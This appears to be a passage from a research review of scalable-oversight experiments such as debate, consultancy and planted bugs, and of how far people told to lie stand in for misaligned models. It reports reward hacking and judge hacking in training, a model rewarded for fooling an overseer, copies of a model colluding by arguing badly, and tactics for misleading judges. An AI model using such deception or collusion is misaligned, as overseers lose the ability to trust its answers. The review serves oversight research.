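The 27% and 54% rates measure different things, so they don't show that accidental flaws were twice as easy to find. The 27% is the rate for one particular flaw, while the 54% counts any fault, even a trivial one, in summaries that may have had several faults or none. Without a complete list of the accidental flaws, nobody can calculate what share of them the workers found. If every fault found with help was real, workers without help noticed something wrong in at most 69% of the faulty model summaries.

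The misleading summaries also had accidental faults. Their writers judged that workers without help found an average of 0.62 valid faults per summary, including 0.18 that the writer had not known about. A reader can therefore find a real fault and still miss the one that makes the summary misleading.

Saunders and colleagues didn't know whether their workers' misses were random or systematic, and considered this a large caveat. Random misses average out if a model trains on enough human ratings. But if workers consistently overlook one kind of flaw, a model trained on more of their ratings learns more reliably that this kind is acceptable.

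### Bugs inserted by hand

In the other project, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors then described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. For comparison, the researchers used bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself and that an earlier reviewer had clearly pointed out.

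Other contractors then reviewed both sets. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, and typically spent about fifty minutes on each piece. Their reviews covered all the serious problems less often when the bugs were inserted than when they were natural. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average.

This suggests that planted bugs are harder to find, but the comparison is biased because it included only accidental bugs that somebody had already caught. Suppose half of all accidental bugs are easy, with a 90% chance that a reviewer catches them, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. On average, a reviewer catches 50%. But nine out of ten bugs that a first reviewer catches are easy, so a second reviewer catches 82% of them. Planted bugs with a 60% catch rate would then look harder to find than accidental bugs (60% against 82%), although they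 were easier than the average accidental bug (50%).

Some evidence suggests that reviewers overlook serious accidental errors. McAleese and colleagues took ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". A second contractor gave such answers a substantially lower rating only 6% of the time. The figure was 24% when a language model claimed to have found a problem and a contractor read its criticism. The two percentages cover different selections of answers, so the difference between them doesn't measure how many errors the second contractor missed. But two people reading without the model's criticism would probably have missed some of the errors.

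### Whether the planted errors were hard to find

A worker paid by the hour to plant an error may plant an obvious one. To guard against this, McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a language model to test their bugs on, and asked them to make sure it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. This test was lenient, since a bug that the model caught 80% of the time would still pass about half the time, and the researchers didn't strictly enforce it. Even so, it made the bugs noticeably subtler, and the researchers themselves found them harder to spot.

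McAleese and colleagues blamed the reviewers' misses first on short reviews, then on ignorance of particular programming libraries, and only then on the difficulty of the bugs, so clever planting was not the main cause.

Planted errors can still be less obvious than the people who plant them expect. Workers whose only task was to find faults in a summary missed the planted one nearly three quarters of the time. Ought's experts had also overestimated how obvious their false claims about film reviews would be.

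There is good evidence that people can plant errors that most readers miss, but not that these are harder to find than the accidental errors people overlook, because nobody has a representative sample of overlooked accidental errors. Neither project searched systematically for the kind of error that reviewers miss most often.

Planted errors are also a poor substitute for accidental ones in training. McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to point out bugs, mostly using inserted ones, and it learned not to report many types of error that were rare among those. Contractors preferred its criticisms to human-written ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs, but only 63% of the time for natural ones. CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family, so its scores are dated, but the gap between them shows that results for one kind of error don't carry over to the other.

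### Errors that a liar can steer towards

If judges have blind spots, a debate needs to work even when some of their answers are systematically wrong. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025), of the UK's AI Security Institute, considers debates that end in small questions for a human judge. The judge gets up to a fraction ε of these questions wrong, and nobody knows which ones.

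*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* shows that a debater with unlimited computing power, facing an equally powerful opponent, can win exactly when there is an argument that withstands errors in a fraction ε of the judge's answers. If 70 of 100 pieces of evidence support a claim and the argument needs only 51, it can withstand 19 wrong answers. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps can't withstand any. True claims that have only fragile arguments therefore lose, as they do in prover-estimator debate.

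Wei Dai, who had earlier questioned Ought's results, asked how anyone could verify a value of ε by experiment. Many questions a human judge would have to answer have no known correct answer to compare with. Experiments on stories and physics puzzles can estimate the error rate for those subjects. But an average over randomly chosen questions would underestimate the error rate if a debater can steer the debate towards questions that judges get wrong.

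Other recent work gives reasons to expect such errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) that evaluators' biases can make them err systematically. Their reanalysis suggests that some earlier protocols looked effective partly because the human evaluators knew things that the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that if people's judgement of some kind of research is systematically flawed, AI systems that do that research can produce misleading results without intending to.

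In September 2026, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, separated two ways in which a false claim can survive a check. The check itself may fail to expose the falsehood, or the person may carry it out wrongly. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does so. In the worst case a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

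1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

In their example, a conference organiser reviews a schedule that an AI system has written. The organiser lists every requirement for the schedule, such as no speaker having two sessions at once, and checks one at random. If there are *J* requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a correct check exposes this with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the AI system replies. So *q* is 1 − 1/*J*.

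The organiser rejects the schedule after one failed check and accepts it after enough passes in a row. The invented figures below assume a stronger check that exposes a false claim half the time, a 5% limit on accepting false claims, and an AI system that always answers adequately when its claim is true.

| Checks the person carries out correctly | Chance that a false claim passes one check, at most | Passes needed | Chance that a true claim is accepted, at least |
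|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 5 | 100% |
| 95% | 52.5% | 5 | 77% |
| 80% | 60% | 6 | 26% |

The organiser can make up for occasional mistakes with at most one extra check, but each check adds another chance of rejecting a true claim. Splitting a review into small pieces therefore helps only if people make far fewer mistakes on the pieces than on the whole review.

The limit on false claims holds against any strategy, including one that adapts to earlier questions, only because *c* is a minimum that must hold for every answer the AI system might give, not an average rate for accidental flaws. Suppose a correct check always exposes the flaw, and the judges miss an average flaw 30% of the time and the hardest kind 80% of the time. Somebody who set *c* at 70% would accept a claim after three passes and expect at most 2.7% of false claims to get through. If a dishonest expert always planted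 the hardest kind of flaw, 51.2% would get through. Setting *c* at 20% would restore the 5% limit but require fourteen passes in a row, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim would be practically zero.

Zhang and colleagues leave *c* for each application to supply, and they tested their method only with language models, so they have no estimate of *c* for people. Estimating it would require many people to check the same planted flaw, to show whether it fools nearly all of them or only a few. Ought's film-review experiment came closest. Its judges disagreed, which suggests that many flaws didn't fool everyone, but each step had too few judges to reliably identify the flaws that fool 80% of people.

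## How far a person told to lie resembles a capable misaligned model

In all six experiments, people argued for wrong answers because researchers had asked or paid them to. The researchers wanted to learn about misaligned models, which are AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend and may mislead those developers. How much a person's lies reveal about a model's depends partly on whether the judge caught the person lying.

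### Why failures should carry over better than successes

Experiments with people told to lie are better evidence that a procedure will fail against a capable misaligned model than that it will work. If a student talks a judge into a wrong answer, a model that argues better than the student could use the same tactic, so the procedure will probably fail against the model too. But even if the judge sees through the student, the model may find a tactic the student didn't think of.

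Barnes and colleagues reasoned that if a set of rules for their physics debates survived the hardest questions and the most devious liars they could find, they would have a mechanism for training models with superhuman expertise. They added in a footnote that they might well remain unsure whether such a result would hold for superhuman debaters, and that becoming confident of this "seems like a very hard problem".

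They also thought a failed procedure would ideally reveal a clear problem that explained why debate can't work for some class of questions, though it might reveal only a question and a dishonest strategy that reliably won. A clear problem is safer to generalize to models, because other researchers can check whether the explanation applies to models too. A dishonest strategy might have kept winning because of the particular people on the honest side.

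### An abler honest expert

The argument about the student assumes that only the liar improves. But in debate, the honest expert would be a model too, probably a copy of the liar. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, debates between more proficient models should therefore give more accurate verdicts, as long as their skill at refuting grows along with their skill at arguing.

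Khan and colleagues tested something close to this in their debates between language models. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. If *C* is the honest debater's rating for correct answers and *W* is the dishonest debater's rating for wrong ones, the honest debater wins with probability

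1 / (1 + 10^((*W* − *C*)/400))

The honest debater's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two debaters' ratings. With a 200-point lead, the honest debater wins 76% of the time, even if both ratings then rise by 300 points. In a tournament of 20 debaters built from four models, the honest debater's lead grew as debaters became more persuasive overall, so the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was more accurate when stronger debaters faced each other.

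With consultants, greater persuasiveness had the opposite effect. Khan and colleagues had a model write several versions of each argument and kept the one that a second model rated most persuasive. The judge became less accurate as the number of versions increased, because the selection helped consultants arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Developers had already trained these models to argue well for correct answers, so the models may have had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

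This is good evidence that a stronger liar won't necessarily win against an equally strong opponent. But it comes from one kind of task, in which software confirmed that quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues note that without such a check, the dishonest debater could invent an alternative story and the judge couldn't tell.

Some of the failures with human judges may also disappear with better honest experts. When human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment chose the wrong debater, the commonest reason was a weak argument for the right answer, usually with badly chosen quotes. Honest debaters at New York University had often failed in the same way. But many failures in the human experiments had other causes:

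| What went wrong | Would an abler honest expert have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| An honest New York debater didn't quote the decisive passage | Probably, since the passage was in the story |
| Ought's honest expert could only quote the film review | No, because the rules ruled out an explanation |
| OpenAI's dishonest debater switched between two meanings of a phrase | Partly, since the honest debater saw the trick but had too little space to explain it |
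| Neither physics debater could find the false step in a long argument | Only if the dishonest debater didn't improve as well |
| A New York consultant withheld the key evidence | No, because no honest expert took part |

The long physics arguments are the most worrying case. Barnes suggested that models might be able to use this strategy even though people "aren't naturally very good" at it. That seems plausible, since the strategy requires many claims that both debaters are equally unsure about, and a model can write and assess claims much faster than a person. If she is right, experiments with people underestimate the problem, and a more capable honest debater wouldn't necessarily solve it.

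In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied debates between models about code, logic and mathematics. Debate beat consultancy only when the judge, a weaker model, was above some threshold of capability. Irving and Askell had suspected something similar about human judges in 2019. So a procedure that works while the debaters are only a little more capable than the judge could stop working as they improve, since the judge may not improve at all.

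However, debate can still help when the gap between the debaters and the judge is wide. Carro and colleagues presumed that their human judges were further behind the debaters than any of their model judges were, yet the people became more accurate after reading debates, while most of the models didn't. People and models differ as judges in other ways, so the comparison can't show how wide the gap can get before debate stops helping.

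The earlier experiments also don't settle whether models lie better than people. The New York debaters lied better than GPT-4, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet lied better than the people in Liu and colleagues' quiz. Most of the people in the quiz had presumably practiced less than the New York debaters, and both models are now out of date. Experimenters who want a safe margin should assume that a current model lies better than the people in these studies.

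### Training as a search for what works

A dishonest debater tries a few tactics and remembers which ones worked. Reinforcement learning can try thousands.

Suppose one in every 1,000 arguments an expert might write would fool a particular judge. A person who tries ten has about a 1% chance of finding one. A training run that tries 5,000 has a 99% chance, and will then teach the model to produce more arguments like the one that worked. A weakness too rare to matter much against a person could therefore decide the outcome of training.

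Researchers have observed models learning to exploit a judge in this way without being told to mislead it. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes experiments in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model solved mathematics problems and a language model scored its answers. When the researchers trained a single model on these scores, the scores kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell.

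Debate training reduced the problem, and correct answers increased along with the scores. But an opponent doesn't always prevent it. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, a report from the previous month, describes debaters winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. According to that report, debate training usually updates only the debaters, so a tactic that fools the judge keeps working. The New York judges, by contrast, learned the liars' habits, and a tactic that fooled them in March might have failed in June.

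Extra rounds of debate may help. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 debated before weaker judges, and the researchers selected the arguments that the judge preferred. This sometimes favoured arguments that suited the judge's quirks, but less so in longer debates. The benefit in these tests came from having the model that proposed the answers face a critic at all. Optimising the critic as well gave no measurable further benefit.

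Training can also reward a model directly for deception, which is the closest equivalent of paying a person to lie. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a word game in which a model earned extra reward for fooling a careless overseer. With that reward, the model's average true score fell from 2.78 to 1.73, while the overseer's estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00.

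The judges in the Google DeepMind experiments and in the tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 were models, and the overseer in the word game was a short program. People may have fewer weaknesses that a search can find, or different ones. None of the six human experiments can show which, because no human debater made anything like 5,000 attempts on one judge.

A reader of Barnes and colleagues' report raised a related worry. Developers can measure honesty only on questions whose answers they know. A model might learn to convince people rather than to convince them of the truth, and the difference would appear only on questions that nobody could check. Another reader shared the worry but thought researchers would have to run many debates with human judges to find out how serious it was.

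### How often the liar lies

Judges in the human experiments expected one of the two debaters, or half of all consultants, to deceive them. A misaligned model might almost always answer correctly and mislead people only when it had something to gain.

The New York results show how much this matters. Judges sided with about 88% of honest consultants and 40% of dishonest ones, so they doubted 12% of the honest ones and 60% of the dishonest ones. Suppose these rates stay the same when the consultant is honest a fraction *h* of the time. The chance that an answer is right although the judge doubts it is then

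0.12*h* / (0.12*h* + 0.6(1 − *h*))

| Share of answers that are right | Chance that an answer is right if the judge finds it convincing | Chance that an answer is right if the judge doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 17% |
| 75% | 87% | 38% |
| 95% | 98% | 79% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 95% |

Half of the answers in the experiment are wrong, so a judge should reject an answer that seems doubtful. If 95% were right, a doubtful answer would still be right about four times in five. A judge who only wants to be right as often as possible should then accept every answer, so every lie would succeed. Accepting every answer becomes the best policy for such a judge once the consultant is right more than five times in six.

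Adding an opponent doesn't remove the difficulty of finding rare lies. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, ten of which are lies, and a second model argues against every answer. If judges are right 84% of the time, as they were in the New York debates, they reject about eight of the lies and about 158 of the 990 true answers. Somebody then has to recheck more than 160 answers to find eight lies, which may be worthwhile if a single lie could do great damage.

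Judges may also become less alert. Recchia and colleagues point out that experiments in which the adviser is wrong half the time can't show whether people trust a model too much when they know it is usually right. They tested this with 106 freelancers and 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated which answer was correct, read an answer from GPT-4, and estimated again. They then spent about twenty minutes researching online and gave a final estimate. The researchers had told them the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of the questions.

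Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote that they had no choice but to lean towards the model's answer, because "more often than not, AI is correct". Participants were right 74% of the time, or 73% if they also received the model's suggestions for what to research. They would have done about as well by copying GPT-4's answers.

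The participants moved towards wrong answers less strongly than towards right ones, so they weren't accepting everything. But GPT-4's errors were accidental, and nobody chose the subjects that would be hardest to check. A model that chose when to mislead could deceive people more effectively. Most experiments leave out this choice. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results apply to an average claim rather than to the claims a liar would find easiest to defend.

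Using so many lies lets experimenters collect fewer judgements. If half of the answers are lies, 100 judgements include about 50 lies. If 1% are, experimenters need about 5,000 judgements to see as many. An experiment with frequent lies can show how well judges resist a lie when they are looking for one, but testing whether they keep looking when lies are rare requires a separate experiment, more like the one by Recchia and colleagues.

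OpenAI's debates also relied on the assumption that exactly one debater was honest. Two models might both lie, especially early in training. Barnes and colleagues argued that this wouldn't change the best strategy. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy when the other debater is honest or lying as expected, a model that plays as well as possible will be honest. But the model still has to learn to play that way. If judges reward only complete honesty, a debater that lies slightly less than its opponent may score no better, and then training can't build on the improvement.

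One reader thought that judges would tend to catch the more blatant liar first, which would reward the other debater for lying less. This depends on judges caring about false statements on side issues, because a debater whose opponent exposes one can always reply that the point is irrelevant.

### Rules that human liars kept

People in these experiments lied about physics, a review or a story, and otherwise did what the researchers asked. OpenAI's backtracking and Ought's Most Interesting Branch both relied on this cooperation, which a misaligned model might withhold.

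Barnes and colleagues deliberately allowed rules that depended on human debaters' good faith, because they thought such rules were acceptable when developers had another way to make a model behave as the rule required. Backtracking meets this test fairly well, because developers can question a saved copy of a model whether or not the model cooperates. Every other good-faith rule needs its own way to make a model comply, and the rule's success with people doesn't show that one exists.

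Human liars can also tell researchers afterwards what they were doing. Barnes and colleagues could report that the debater who asked what "varying" density meant was playing for time, which the transcript alone wouldn't have shown. Researchers studying a misaligned model would have to work out its tactics from transcripts, without a reliable account from the model, so they might miss some that a person would have explained.

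### Copies of one model

Most of the human liars worked alone, whereas developers can run many copies of a model. If both debaters are copies of the same model, each can predict what the other knows, which could help the honest side.

Barnes and colleagues used a version of rock-paper-scissors to show why copies of a model might find it hard to coordinate against each other. Four copies play in two teams of two. A team loses if its members choose different moves, and teammates can't communicate secretly. If a player reasons that rock is the obvious choice, their teammate will too, but the opponents can follow the same reasoning and play paper. If the players choose at random instead, teammates match only a third of the time.

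Dishonest copies under cross-examination would face the same problem.

However, the opponent's knowledge protects the judge only if the opponent uses it. In the human experiments, the honest expert was trying to win, or at least had no reason to lose. If two copies of a misaligned model both wanted the same wrong answer to succeed, the one assigned to defend the right answer could deliberately argue badly. The prospect of winning is supposed to prevent this, but a misaligned model may care about something other than its score. None of the six experiments tested what happens when both experts secretly want the same outcome.

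A tactic could also spread faster among copies of a model than among people. In New York, people shared what they had learned in feedback sessions, so the judges also heard about successful deceptions. If a model learned a successful deception in training, every copy could use it, and the judges wouldn't necessarily find out.

### Lying because someone asked

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that a lie requires the speaker to believe that the claim is false. Some of New York University's writers in 2022 may therefore not have lied when they argued for wrong answers, because they didn't know which answer was correct, and a few may have believed the wrong answer they defended. The judge ends up with the wrong answer either way, but a writer who believes it may defend it more naturally than one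 who doesn't.

An assigned lie also differs from one that somebody chooses to tell. Everyone in the experiment has agreed to the lie, so the liar has little cause for guilt and no punishment to fear. This could make people calmer and more convincing. It could also make them try less hard, because they lose little if they fail. Some of the New York debaters did give up. None of the six experiments compared assigned liars with people who had their own reasons to deceive, so the size and direction of the difference are unknown.

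Carro and colleagues cite psychological research finding that lying takes mental effort, that liars often give longer accounts, and that practice makes lying easier. The New York debates partly fit these findings, since dishonest debaters tended to take longer over their speeches. Carro and colleagues doubt that such findings apply straightforwardly to AI systems, which work differently from human minds. If effort limits human liars, a model may not have the same limitation.

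Their own experiment measured whether models argue better for what they believe. They asked four models 300 questions that have no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They kept the 145 on which each model's view stayed the same when the wording changed, and treated that view as the model's belief. The models then debated these questions, and another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which side the model believed, it rated the arguments against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that the effort of lying might produce more elaborate arguments, which look better.

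The judge's own opinions are a simpler explanation. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a question in 84.5% of the repeated trials, whichever models were arguing. If the judge tended to agree with the debaters, they would have won more often when defending their own views, even if they argued no better for them. That would also explain how they could write better arguments for the other side and still lose. The result is therefore weak evidence that belief makes a model more persuasive or that an assigned liar argues worse than a sincere one.

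Another part of the experiment may reveal more about motives. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues described to a model a judge whose opinions conflicted with its own, and let the model choose which side to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they were told nothing about the judge's opinions. So these models adapted their position to what the judge would accept, even though no one had instructed them to defend a falsehood. The human liars could not choose a side, because the researchers had assigned them an answer to defend.

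### Models told to lie

Experiments with models in the dishonest role remove one difference between the stand-in and the real thing. The liar has a model's skills, though it still lies on instruction. Human judges did better with debate than with a single adviser in all of these experiments:

| Experiment | Who argued | Judges' accuracy with debate | Judges' accuracy with a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
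| New York University, 2023 | People | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% | 48.8% |

Debate was nine or ten percentage points ahead each time. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the tasks differed greatly. The New York group had also replaced the experts with GPT-4 and found no advantage for debate.

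Khan and colleagues provide the strongest of these results. In their final tests, 21 trained judges made 953 judgements across several comparison conditions. Judges made a little over half as many mistakes in debates as in consultancies, where they heard from a single adviser. When the adviser misled them, the judges had usually failed to draw out the key quotes, as also happened with dishonest human consultants.

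Khan and colleagues were surprised to find that judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript. This is some evidence that judges don't need to take an active part, at least when the debaters are models and a quotation can settle the matter.

The judges in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues were ordinary people recruited online. The reported percentages imply that 92 people judged debates and 80 questioned a single adviser. The debate group improved from 38 correct answers to 53, while the adviser group went from 41 to 39 but became more confident.

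These figures don't firmly establish that debate is better than consultancy. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. If debate were no better than consultancy, chance would still produce a final gap of nine points or more about one time in four. The evidence that the debate group improved is stronger.

In both experiments, the models' developers had trained them to be honest. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to stick to a consistent line, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have converged on the same position in different words. A model with its own reason to deceive wouldn't need that instruction. These experiments therefore test how well judges cope with a model's skill at arguing, but like the experiments with human liars, they don't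 test the effect of its motives.

A model with such a motive could be harder to study than one that lies on request, because it might answer honestly throughout the experiment. The judges' high accuracy would then not measure how well they handle its lies. When experimenters assign the dishonest role, they know which answers are false and can count how many the judges accept.
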